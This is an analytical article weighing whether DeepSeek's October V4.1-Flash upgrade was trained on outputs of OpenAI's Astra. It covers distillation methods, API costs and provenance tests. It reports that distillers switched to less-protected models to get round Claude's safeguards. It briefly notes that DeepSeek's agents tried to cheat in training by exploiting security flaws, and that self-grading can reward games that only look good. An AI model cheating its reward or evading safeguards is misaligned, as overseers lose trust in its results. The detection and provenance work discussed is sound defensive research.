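Some of the restrictions began just before Astra went on sale. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, reports that one of them covered API accounts created after August 31, three days before Astra's release. It also reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic. If that is right, there was a lot of unmet demand for a strong American model in the same weeks that OpenAI began selling one.

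Anthropic reported in September that Zhipu had tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, and gave up when the safeguards interfered. Zhipu's employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. In October, as 许 reported, Anthropic warned that distillers could get around one company's defences by switching to less protected models. Two weeks later, The Information reported that Astra had become distillers' top target.

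The pattern then seems to have repeated with OpenAI. The Information's follow-up article, *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, describes Chinese developers rushing to Google's latest models after both Anthropic and OpenAI had acted against distillation. This fits the idea that labs distill whichever models are easiest to access. But the follow-up comes from the same outlet as the October report and again relies on unnamed people with direct knowledge, so it doesn't independently confirm that report.

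There are two problems with using this shift as evidence against DeepSeek. First, Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects. If some distillers collected data without being noticed, the true reduction was smaller than 90 to 99 percent, and those distillers had less need to go elsewhere. Second, the figure refers mainly to reasoning, and OpenAI doesn't show customers Astra's full reasoning either. A lab that moved from Claude to Astra would have had to find some way to get the reasoning, or settle for final answers and records of agent tasks.

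Astra was also the most powerful model OpenAI had released, so many Chinese labs would probably have tried it even if Claude had stayed as easy to distil. And the shift to Astra was among Chinese labs as a group. It applies to DeepSeek in particular only if Anthropic was right that DeepSeek had been collecting Claude's outputs on a large scale in July and so had a supply to replace.

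## The case that DeepSeek's own training explains the gains

DeepSeek's published explanation of how its models improve does not involve Astra. DeepSeek wrote the documents before the October 28 report, so they are not a denial of it. But they describe training that could plausibly have produced the October gains without Astra, and DeepSeek had already made gains of that size before Astra went on sale.

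### Self-feedback reinforcement learning

DeepSeek explained the upgrade's training in a single sentence. In the Chinese release note, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, it credited reinforcement learning based on self-feedback with making the model better at building whole projects from scratch, such as games and 3D models. It didn't describe the method, but the general technique works like this:

1. The model gets a request, such as a racing game that runs in a browser, and makes several separate attempts.
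2. The model then acts as the judge. It scores each finished game, usually against a list of criteria. Does the game start? Does the car stop at walls? Can the player win?
3. The training software compares each score with the average for that request.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to do what it did in the better attempts, and less likely to do what it did in the worse ones.
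5. The cycle starts again with another request.

Suppose four attempts score 2, 4, 5 and 9 out of 10. The average is 5, so training pushes the model away from the first two attempts, ignores the third and pushes strongly toward the fourth. The model didn't need an example of a good racing game, because it made one by chance and rated it highly.

Software can grade many programming tasks by running tests on the result, but no simple test can check whether a 3D model of the Forbidden City looks right. For tasks like that, developers traditionally paid people to rate answers and trained a separate model to predict the ratings. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on the previous generation, DeepSeek wrote that it had dropped the separate model. Instead, the model being trained graded its own attempts against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improved its grading along with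 its answers. This is the published method closest to the one in the October note. DeepSeek had already used the term "self-feedback" in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) for letting V3 vote on answers to open-ended questions.

V4.1-Flash is also better equipped to judge games than the July version of V4-Flash, which accepted only text. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the new model can inspect screenshots of its work and correct what it sees. A text-only model can read a game's code but may miss visual faults, such as an invisible road.

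The method can't reinforce something the model never does, and it rewards whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge grades screenshots, the model may learn to make games that look good in screenshots but break when someone plays them. DeepSeek reported a related problem during training, when its agents often tried to cheat, sometimes by exploiting recently disclosed security flaws.

DeepSeek hasn't disclosed how many projects the model practised on, who or what wrote the requests and criteria, or whether V4.1-Flash was the only judge. It also hasn't said whether the model studied finished projects before it began practising, and if so, who made them.

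### How DeepSeek trained the September version

DeepSeek has published much more about the September version than about the October upgrade, which was probably trained in a similar way. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, describes three stages of post-training. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. The second is reinforcement learning, and the third is on-policy distillation, which merges the skills of many specialist models into one.

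DeepSeek attributed "essentially all of the observed gains" to training tasks that were more numerous, more varied and easier to check, and it claimed no new algorithms.

Agents build most of a coding task. One agent picks a starting point in a public software project or a record of someone's coding session. It designs a difficult change and specifies what a correct solution must do, including which existing features must keep working. Another agent writes the tests, sets up an isolated copy of the project and removes anything that could give away the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector checks whether the tests are fair and hard to cheat. A repair agent fixes any faults the inspector finds, and the task is checked again. For office work, DeepSeek built imitation versions of business software and recreated situations in which its employees had reported the model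 failing.

DeepSeek ran millions of these isolated environments at once, up from hundreds of thousands for V4. It also reported that scores kept rising as it added more reinforcement learning, and that it could go further by blending several trained versions and restarting from the blend. This is the best argument in the report for DeepSeek's side, because if the scores were still rising in September, another five weeks of the same training could have produced much of the October gain.

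The largest October gain was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but DeepSeek had made a gain more than twice as large on that test in September, too early for Astra to have contributed much. The September version of V4.1-Flash scored 31.2, up 24 points from V4-Flash's 7.0. However, V4.1-Flash also had a new architecture, about twice as many parameters and new initial training, so post-training explains only part of the September gain.

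### Distillation from DeepSeek's own models

In DeepSeek's technical report, "distillation" refers to training a model on the outputs of the company's own specialist models, so the word is not an admission that it copied a competitor. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, each with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then used them as teachers for one general model. V4 had more than ten teachers, and V4.1-Flash had more than 40.

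"On-policy" means the student learns from text it has written itself. At each token, the teacher computes its own probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In the insurance office from earlier, the new colleague would draft his own replies while the experienced one corrected him word by word. A model trained on a competitor's answers learns from text another model wrote, which is more like giving the new colleague the folder.

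*DeepSeek-V4* gives the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{E_i})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is one of the $N$ teachers and $w_i$ is that teacher's weight. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. Suppose only two next tokens are possible. The teacher gives them 90% and 10%, and the student gives each 50%. $D_{KL}$ is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the student moves to 80% and 20%, it falls to about 0.04.

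Astra can't have been one of these teachers. The calculation needs a probability for every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000, and DeepSeek's system gets those probabilities by loading the teacher's weights. OpenAI doesn't give its customers the weights or the full set of probabilities. The teachers were probably all DeepSeek's own models, because the company wrote that the best teachers could come from different stages of its model development, though it didn't explicitly rule out other companies' open-weight models.

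Astra's text could still have influenced the student indirectly. If DeepSeek had fine-tuned a coding specialist model on Astra's answers, the student would have learned some of Astra's traits from that model. The table shows where Astra's text could enter each stage if the upgrade followed the September recipe.

| Stage | What the model learns from | How Astra's text could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked examples | Directly, as examples to imitate |
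| Reinforcement learning | Scores for its own attempts | Through the tasks, the criteria or the grading |
| On-policy distillation | Teachers' probabilities | Through a teacher that had trained on it |

Supervised fine-tuning is the easiest way for another model's outputs to enter the training. DeepSeek's report doesn't identify the models that generated the fine-tuning examples, or those used in the coding sessions that employees and outside partners supplied. Some of those people may have been using a competitor's model, although DeepSeek describes the sessions as a source of tasks, not of answers to imitate.

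### V4-Flash's rise between April and July

The best evidence that DeepSeek didn't need Astra is the July 31 update of V4-Flash, which kept the April preview's architecture and size. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, the model's score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index rose from 40 to 50, while V4-Pro scored 44. The office-work scores in the table come from The Decoder's *New Deepseek Flash model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna*.

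| Test | April preview | July version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (technical jobs in a terminal) | 61.8 | 82.7 | 20.9 |
| GDPval (office work, Elo rating) | 1,189 | 1,559 | 370 |
| τ³-Bench Banking (customer service with tools) | about 23 | 31.1 | about 8 |

On the usual Elo scale, the July version's 370-point lead means its work should beat the April version's about 89% of the time. The July version also used 12% fewer tokens, so DeepSeek had already raised scores while shortening outputs, as it claimed to do again in October.

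The October upgrade raised V4.1-Flash's index score by about five points in a little over five weeks, while the July update raised V4-Flash's by ten points in 14 weeks. The October gain was slightly faster per week, but the two gains were measured on different versions of the index, and the difference is too small to mean much. Neither the size nor the speed of the October gain requires a new source of help to explain it.

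One weakness of the comparison is that the April model was a preview. DeepSeek may have left many easy improvements for the final version, whereas V4.1-Flash had gone through extensive reinforcement learning before its September launch.

A more serious problem is that nobody outside DeepSeek knows what went into the July version. DeepSeek didn't explain how the new fine-tuning differed from the old, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, a description of the model for developers, lists the data collection method as "Undisclosed". Anthropic says DeepSeek collected exchanges with Claude that July. Depending on their dates, some of those exchanges could have gone into the update, and so could older material. The comparison therefore shows that DeepSeek could improve a model this much without Astra, but not that it could do so without any American model.

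### Researchers who think distillation matters less

Some researchers argue that distillation explains less of Chinese companies' progress than the American companies suggest. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, made this case in February in his newsletter, Interconnects, in a post titled *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* His main reason is that reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts. Generating them takes most of the computing power, and another model's answers can't replace them. A company with a large collection of Astra's answers would still have to do that work itself.

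Lambert developed the argument in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He thinks that distillation mostly supplies examples for the early part of post-training, and that its share of the final performance has shrunk as companies have scaled up reinforcement learning. He also doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because that would cost too much and the models' grades would be too unreliable to help much.

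His other reasons apply directly to Astra. He considers it very hard to train on answers without the reasoning behind them, and OpenAI hides most of Astra's reasoning. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. The teams on two open projects, Olmo and OpenThoughts, struggled to improve their training recipes by switching to stronger teachers. So Astra's strength alone doesn't show that its answers would have helped DeepSeek much.

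*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), written by someone at the AI company Zyphra, similarly describes distilled data as mostly a starting point and attributes the big gains to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zyphra distils other models itself, so the writer knows the technique from practice. In this account, Chinese companies distil because it's much cheaper and less trouble than paying human experts for similar data.

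Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also treats distillation as a shortcut that only some labs rely on, and predicts that losing it would set those labs back temporarily. But it says independent labs would suffer more than big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data, and DeepSeek is an independent lab.

#### Does the argument still hold for DeepSeek?

In February, Lambert expected DeepSeek's exchanges to have a negligible effect, partly because Anthropic had then attributed only about 150,000 to the company. That number later grew. For the two larger campaigns, by Moonshot and MiniMax, he estimated 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and thought the combined total of 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model.

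At the same rate, the 12.1 million exchanges in Anthropic's September allegation would contain roughly 120 to 300 billion tokens, or 6 to 15 times the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset. By Lambert's measure, DeepSeek's alleged collection was no longer negligible. Exchanges from agents may be shorter or repeat a lot of text, so the useful amount could be much smaller. These figures also concern Claude, and nobody has published a comparable count for DeepSeek's use of Astra.

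His argument about reinforcement learning is stronger because it doesn't depend on how much data DeepSeek collected. But it mainly addresses how much distillation contributes to a whole model. The October upgrade was a small improvement to an already good model, and a modest amount of outside data could account for a larger share of that improvement than of the whole model's abilities.

### How both explanations could be true

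Showing that DeepSeek could have made the gains alone rebuts one possible argument for distillation, that the gains were too large for DeepSeek's own methods, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek did make them alone. The Information's report relies on people who say they know what happened, and they could be right even if DeepSeek didn't need Astra.

DeepSeek's silence about Astra is also weak evidence that it didn't train on the model's outputs. Release notes rarely list training data, and a company that had trained on a competitor's outputs without permission would have good reason not to mention it. DeepSeek was paying attention to Astra, since its September technical report names Astra as one of the top models that V4.1-Flash "closely approaches".

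The two explanations are compatible, because reinforcement learning works much better when the model already succeeds some of the time. Suppose the model produces a working racing game in 1 of 100 attempts and makes eight attempts per request. The chance that at least one works is only about 8%, so most requests give it no working game to learn from. If it first studies a few thousand complete projects by Astra and its success rate rises to 1 in 8, that chance rises to 66%. DeepSeek could then do most of the remaining training with self-feedback and truthfully credit it for the result. An engineer who had watched the training stall without Astra's examples could also truthfully say that DeepSeek relied on them heavily.

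DeepSeek's explanation also covers only some of the gains. The company credits self-feedback with making the model better at building projects, but gives no cause for the higher scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 or Humanity's Last Exam. In September, DeepSeek had named Terminal-Bench 4.0 as a weak spot because its tasks need expert scientific knowledge, so it had a reason to work on that weakness with or without distillation. But Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a model moves into an area where American labs are far ahead, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 comes close to fitting that description, since Claude Opus 5 had scored 51.8 on it, against 31.2 for the September version of V4.1-Flash.

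## How much Astra's outputs could have added, and whether outsiders could tell

Training on a stronger model's text can improve a model a lot or even make it worse, depending on what the text contains and what the model can already do. DeepSeek would have gained much more from some kinds of Astra output than from others, and the most useful kinds are not always the easiest to detect afterwards.

### From full probabilities to plain text

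Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised the term in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their student learned to match all of the teacher's probabilities, not just its top answer. For one token of a language model, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

Here $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, $p_T$ is the teacher's probability for that token and $p_S$ is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

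Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and each city name is one token. The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. From this one example, the student learns the answer and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. Hinton and his colleagues strengthened this effect with a setting called temperature, which flattens the probabilities before the student trains on them. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 69%, 21% and 10%, so the less likely tokens count for more.

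An API customer can't calculate this loss for Astra, because OpenAI sends back only the tokens that Astra chose. The customer can still train a student to make that text more likely. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, use this standard loss, which for a single answer is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_S(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

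Here $x$ is the prompt, $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. If Astra wrote "Canberra", training raises the student's probability for "Canberra", but the example contains nothing about Sydney.

The two losses are closely related. If the teacher answered the same prompt thousands of times, "Sydney" would appear in about 8% of the answers, and the average text loss would approach the full loss (at a temperature of 1). So the text carries the same information about the teacher, but only one sample at a time, and a developer who has only text needs much more of it.

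### Grades and worked tasks

A developer can also use a stronger model as the grader in reinforcement learning, instead of letting the student score its own attempts. In GRPO, the type of reinforcement learning that *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) lists for DeepSeek's earlier V4-Flash, the push toward or away from attempt $i$ is usually

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar{r}$ is the average score for the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. For the four racing games from earlier, which scored 2, 4, 5 and 9, the pushes are about −1.2, −0.4, 0 and +1.6. If Astra had been the judge, it would have contributed four numbers, and every word the student learned from would still have been the student's own. That could improve the student's games considerably while leaving almost nothing of Astra's style in its writing.

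A student can learn much more from records of Astra working through agent tasks. Each record alternates between what Astra wrote, such as commands and edits, and what the tools returned. The developer normally applies the text loss only to Astra's part, since the student doesn't need to learn to reproduce the tools' output. From enough of these records, a student can learn which file to open first, how to test a fix and when to stop.

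The records don't include Astra's hidden reasoning, where it would consider explanations, reject some and check its work. How much this matters depends on the task. In a maths problem, nearly all the useful work may be hidden, and the customer gets a short solution. In an agent task, Astra does much of its checking by running commands, which the customer can see. It is therefore more plausible that Astra helped on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the upgrade gained the most points, than on Humanity's Last Exam without tools.

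### What imitation has achieved in experiments

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as much as 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the models closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered closely.

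Two years later, Muennighoff and colleagues got a very different result in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a capable open model from Alibaba, on only 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Google Gemini model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem maths competition, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15, and to 17 when the researchers made it generate longer reasoning. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected did hardly any better.

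A thousand examples can't teach a model much new mathematics. Qwen had already learned most of what it needed, and the examples trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. The 2023 student models started out weaker, and most of their examples were ordinary chat answers without long reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues separated these factors more directly. They trained the same small student model on different parts of a teacher's output for 10,000 questions about maths, science, programming and logic. One teacher was DeepSeek-R1, an open model that shows its reasoning, so they could compare answers alone, answers with a short summary of the reasoning, and answers with the full reasoning. They also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which gives customers only answers and summaries. The table shows the percentage accuracy of one student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

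| What the student trained on | MATH500 (competition maths) | JEEBench (physics, chemistry, maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| R1's answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| R1's answers and full reasoning | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

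Training on bare answers made the student worse on all three tests, even though both teachers were far better than the student. This is probably because the student learned to skip steps it would otherwise have written out. The drop on LiveCodeBench seems too large to come from lost programming ability alone, and the student may have stopped writing code in the format the test expects. Training on full reasoning raised the JEEBench score by 15 points, but R1 scores 87.1 there, so the student closed only about a quarter of the gap.

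These results count against the simplest version of the allegation, in which DeepSeek collected a large number of Astra's answers to ordinary questions and trained on them directly. But the student was a small, old model that didn't already reason at length, as V4.1-Flash did. Zhang and colleagues also showed that a determined developer can recover some of the benefit of the reasoning even when it is hidden. None of their experiments used records of agent tasks, which are probably what DeepSeek would have wanted most.

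### What 100,000 agent tasks would cost

Astra's price would not have stopped DeepSeek. The 100-step task from earlier would cost $17.40 with Astra. A task with 20 similar steps needs 40,000 new tokens, 380,000 cached ones and 20,000 tokens of output:

$$0.04 \times \$12.50 + 0.38 \times \$1 + 0.02 \times \$50 = \$1.88$$

The output here includes hidden reasoning. A customer would normally pay for it without seeing it, as Zhang and colleagues describe for GPT-5.4 mini.

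Measured costs provide a check on these invented tasks. *SLIC* (2026), a study of AI agents that design analog circuits, reports that running Astra once on each of at least 840 tasks cost about $276. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives a cost of $0.82 per index task at Astra's low effort setting. Zhang and colleagues paid $173.28 to ask GPT-5.4 mini 10,000 questions, and the same number of tokens from Astra would cost around $2,000.

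| Type of task | Cost per task | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reasoning question, at Zhang and colleagues' token counts | about $0.20 | about $20,000 |
| Circuit design in *SLIC* | at most $0.33 | at most $33,000 |
| Artificial Analysis index task, low effort | $0.82 | $82,000 |
| Agent task with 20 steps (invented) | $1.88 | $188,000 |
| Agent task with 100 steps (invented) | $17.40 | $1.74 million |

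Astra would fail some of the tasks. If it succeeded 60% of the time and DeepSeek kept only the successes, 100,000 usable records of the longest type would cost $2.9 million. Even that is not much for a company that ran millions of practice environments at once.

There was also enough time. Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 54 tokens per second, so writing the 100,000 output tokens in a 100-step task takes about 31 minutes. With about 150 sessions running in parallel, Astra could write its part of 100,000 such tasks in two weeks, not counting the time the tools take.

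Grading would be affordable too, at least for short work. Suppose the student makes eight attempts at each of 100,000 tasks, and Astra reads 20,000 tokens and writes 500 to grade each attempt. Each grade would cost $0.225, for a total of $180,000. Lambert's doubts about the cost of using top American models as graders therefore seem weaker for a small upgrade than for a model's whole training. They are stronger for long agent tasks, where each grade might require reading hundreds of thousands of tokens. His other doubt, about the reliability of the grades, doesn't depend on the price.

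### How a student can pass its teacher

DeepSeek's chart puts V4.1-Flash-1017 above Astra on DeepSWE, the software engineering test. The higher score doesn't rule out that the model learned from Astra's outputs. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on protecting models from distillation, notes that distilled models have matched their teachers and at times surpassed them.

Filtering is one way a student model can outscore its teacher. Suppose a teacher's attempts succeed 95% of the time on the easier half of a set of coding tasks and 45% of the time on the harder half, for an average of 70%. The developer collects eight attempts at each task, runs the tests and discards every failure. The chance that all eight attempts at a harder task fail is 0.55⁸, or less than 1%, so the developer ends up with correct solutions to almost every task. A student that learned well from those solutions could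 score above the teacher's 70% on similar tasks, because it was never trained on the teacher's mistakes.

Filtering can't produce a solution to a task that the teacher never solves. Reinforcement learning sometimes can, because the student learns from its own successes instead of the teacher's. A developer can also concentrate this training on one type of task, while the teacher has to perform well on many types.

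The DeepSWE result neither supports nor rules out distillation. The September version, which owed little or nothing to Astra, scored only 2.8 points below the upgraded model and may already have scored above Astra.

Elsewhere, Astra is still clearly better. It scored 53 on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis' index, while V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 45 on version 4.3.2. In *SLIC*, Astra solved about 91% of the circuit tasks and V4.1-Flash solved 39%. A model trained intensively on coding tasks that software can check would be expected to show this pattern, whoever wrote the examples.

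#### Did the upgrade make the model more like Astra?

If DeepSeek had imitated Astra broadly, V4.1-Flash-1017 should have moved toward Astra on tests that DeepSeek didn't choose. The evidence on this is limited and mixed.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave both versions of V4.1-Flash the same 860 documents. For each document, the two versions judged whether a human or an AI wrote the prose, and which came up with the ideas.

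| Share of correct judgments | September version | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the prose | 80.7% | 74.2% | 92.6% |
| Who had the ideas | 80.2% | 76.0% | 94.2% |
| Both, where an AI wrote up human ideas | 22.4% | 28.9% | 76.5% |

The upgraded model got worse at both judgments overall, and moved toward Astra only on documents where an AI had written up a human's ideas. The 6.5-point drop on prose is larger than chance would normally produce with 860 documents, though a difference in settings could explain some of it. These results are slight evidence against broad imitation of Astra. They are almost no evidence about whether DeepSeek trained on Astra's terminal sessions, because those don't teach a model to recognise AI prose.

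The circuit study may contain an accidental before-and-after comparison of the upgrade. Its researchers ran V4.1-Flash on two batches of 420 tasks at different times, under the same API name. It solved 35.3% of the first batch and 41.9% of the second. Astra solved 91.0% and 90.2%, so the second batch doesn't seem to have been easier. The researchers suspected that DeepSeek had changed the model or how it was run. If the upgrade came between the two batches, it closed about an eighth of the gap to Astra. But *SLIC* doesn't date the batches, and DeepSeek's own training could have produced the same improvement.

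### Guessing the maker from style

People who suspect distillation often start by asking a model who made it. The answer "OpenAI" can result from distillation, but a model can also learn it from the web, which contains a huge amount of text in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT.

Guessing from style has a similar problem. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models to name the company behind each text. V4.1-Flash attributed none of the DeepSeek texts to DeepSeek. It named OpenAI or Anthropic for nearly every text, but so did OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Weaker judges seem to name a famous company when they can't identify the source.

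Claude Fable 5.2 was the best of the five. It named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of the others. As a result, its "OpenAI" answers were right only 39% of the time, so anyone who got that answer for a DeepSeek text would have learned very little.

Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot as the source of 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of K2.6's, but none of Kimi K3's. The three strongest judges mistakenly attributed at least 89% of K3's texts to Claude, which fits Anthropic's claim that Moonshot had distilled Claude. They did the same with Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and they mostly mistook texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models for GPT's.

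Part of this shift could come from the judges' age. Fable 5.2's knowledge ends in June 2026, and a judge that has never seen a new model's writing may attribute it to a familiar company. Desai and colleagues checked for this by looking at the reasons the judges gave. The judges cited few of Claude's distinctive traits for most of the open models they mistook for Claude. The exceptions were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, for which they cited traits such as Claude's dry wit. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shifts. The evidence that those two models resemble Claude is therefore fairly good, though a model can pick up another's style from public text as well as through distillation.

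Desai and colleagues don't single out any DeepSeek model as sharing GPT's traits. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek hasn't, in general, copied OpenAI's prose heavily. It can't settle whether the upgrade was trained on Astra's outputs, because a model could learn to use a terminal from Astra and still write short stories in its old style.

Style also can't identify Astra in particular. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts written by models from 2026. At best, style could show that a DeepSeek text resembles text from OpenAI's models. The resemblance might come from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale two months before Astra.

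### Statistical tests of origin

Researchers have developed more rigorous tests, but most need something only the teacher's owner has. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) explains that such tests are needed because methods based on how similar two models' outputs are can be unreliable. Two models may agree because one learned from the other, because both learned from the same public data, or because both are right.

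*Stemma* (2026) tests whether one model derives from another. It needs only text from the suspect model, but it also needs the other model's scores for every possible next token, which OpenAI doesn't provide for Astra. OpenAI could run such a test itself, but *Stemma* assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test.

Another approach is to watermark the teacher's text and look for the watermark in the student's. A watermarked teacher slightly favours certain tokens in certain contexts, too subtly for a reader to notice. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested whether a watermark survives distillation. A watermarked teacher continued 40,000 snippets of web text by 512 tokens each, producing about 20 million tokens. The researchers trained a smaller model with a different architecture on this text, and the watermark appeared in the student's own writing.

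They also trained a control student on text from the same teacher without the watermark. The test should have wrongly flagged only 1% of the control's texts, but it flagged slightly more. They therefore recommend including control students when setting the threshold for an accusation. An investigator who skips this step will accuse innocent developers somewhat more often than the stated error rate.

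*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) shows that such a signal needs little teacher text. Its fingerprint is a pattern in the teacher's responses to one type of question, here school maths problems. The researchers trained student models on 1,000 examples and varied how many were maths problems. With none, the fingerprint appeared in 0 of 100 test responses. With 50 (5%), it appeared in 57, far above the study's threshold of 22. With 800, it appeared in 93.

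The same students showed the fingerprint in none of 100 responses to general instructions, however much maths they had trained on. An investigator who tests the wrong type of task can therefore find nothing, even when most of the student's training data came from the teacher. If DeepSeek used Astra only for terminal work, a test with essays or trivia questions could miss it.

If OpenAI had put a mark like this in Astra's text before selling it, OpenAI could now look for the mark in V4.1-Flash-1017. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes fingerprints to help owners detect distillation by others. Outsiders would still depend on OpenAI to tell them what the mark was, and a mark revealed only after OpenAI had accused DeepSeek would convince few people.

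### A before-and-after test

DeepSeek has published both versions of the model, which makes a different test possible. vLLM's notes on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* still list the September weights for reproducing earlier results. Since the two versions share a tokenizer and prompt format, an investigator can give them identical text and compare the probabilities they assign to each token.

The investigator collects Astra's responses to a set of new prompts, and another model's responses to the same prompts. Call these texts $A$ and $B$. For each version, the investigator calculates the average log-probability per token, $\ell$, which is higher (closer to zero) when the version finds the text more predictable. The test statistic is

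$$D = \left[\ell_{\text{Oct}}(A) - \ell_{\text{Sep}}(A)\right] - \left[\ell_{\text{Oct}}(B) - \ell_{\text{Sep}}(B)\right]$$

The first bracket measures how much more predictable Astra's text became to the model after the upgrade. Training on Astra's text would raise this number, because lowering the text loss means predicting that text better. Subtracting the second bracket removes changes in predictability that affect any good model's text.

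The numbers in this example are invented:

| Text | September version | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's responses | −1.20 | −1.05 | +0.15 |
| The other model's responses | −1.25 | −1.17 | +0.08 |
| Difference, $D$ | | | +0.07 |

More than half of the 0.15 also appears with the other model's text, so only the remaining 0.07 could be evidence of distillation. It means that each of Astra's tokens became, on average, about 7% more likely relative to the other model's, since $e^{0.07}$ is about 1.07. If the investigator used 2,000 prompts and $D$ varied between them with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average would be 0.5/√2,000, or about 0.011. The 0.07 would then be more than six standard errors from zero, so chance would be very unlikely to explain it.

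The test would be cheap. At 1,000 tokens per prompt, Astra's output would cost $100. The investigator would also need a server with about 614 gigabytes of GPU memory, the minimum in vLLM's notes. One machine with eight NVIDIA H200 chips has enough.

Nobody appears to have published such a test of the two DeepSeek versions by early December 2026, which is a little surprising given the price and the attention the allegation received. One possible reason is that a positive result would be hard to interpret.

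#### What a positive result could mean

A clearly positive $D$ would show that V4.1-Flash had moved toward Astra's way of writing, but not how this happened. Astra had been public for 44 days when the upgrade came out, and its users had presumably posted plenty of its code and text online. DeepSeek could have collected some of it unintentionally, and its partners could have used Astra in the coding sessions they supplied.

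General improvement is a harder problem, because a better model tends to assign higher probability to correct answers, whoever wrote them. If Astra's responses are correct more often than the comparison model's, the upgrade will raise the probability of Astra's responses more, even if DeepSeek never used Astra. The investigator can reduce this effect by choosing a comparison model about as strong as Astra and keeping only prompts that both models answered correctly.

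Training on the outputs of OpenAI's other models could also produce a positive result. Astra's writing probably resembles that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so training on Sol's text would make Astra's text more predictable too. The investigator should repeat the test with Sol's text as $B$. If $D$ falls to about zero, the model has moved toward OpenAI's models in general, and the test can't identify Astra as the source.

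The best check would be to run the same test on an upgrade that can't have involved Astra, such as DeepSeek's July update of V4-Flash. An investigator with the April and July weights could calculate $D$ for that update using the same texts. Any positive value would have to come from something other than Astra's text. An October result of 0.07 would therefore mean very little if July gave 0.06, but it would be much more convincing if July gave zero. The July update would play the same role as the control students in the watermark study.

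#### What a result near zero could mean

A result near zero wouldn't clear DeepSeek. If Astra graded the student's attempts or wrote practice tasks, its prose might not have entered the training text. If DeepSeek also used Claude's text in the upgrade and the investigator chose Claude for comparison, both brackets would rise and the increases would cancel out. Using several comparison models would help, including some DeepSeek had little reason to copy.

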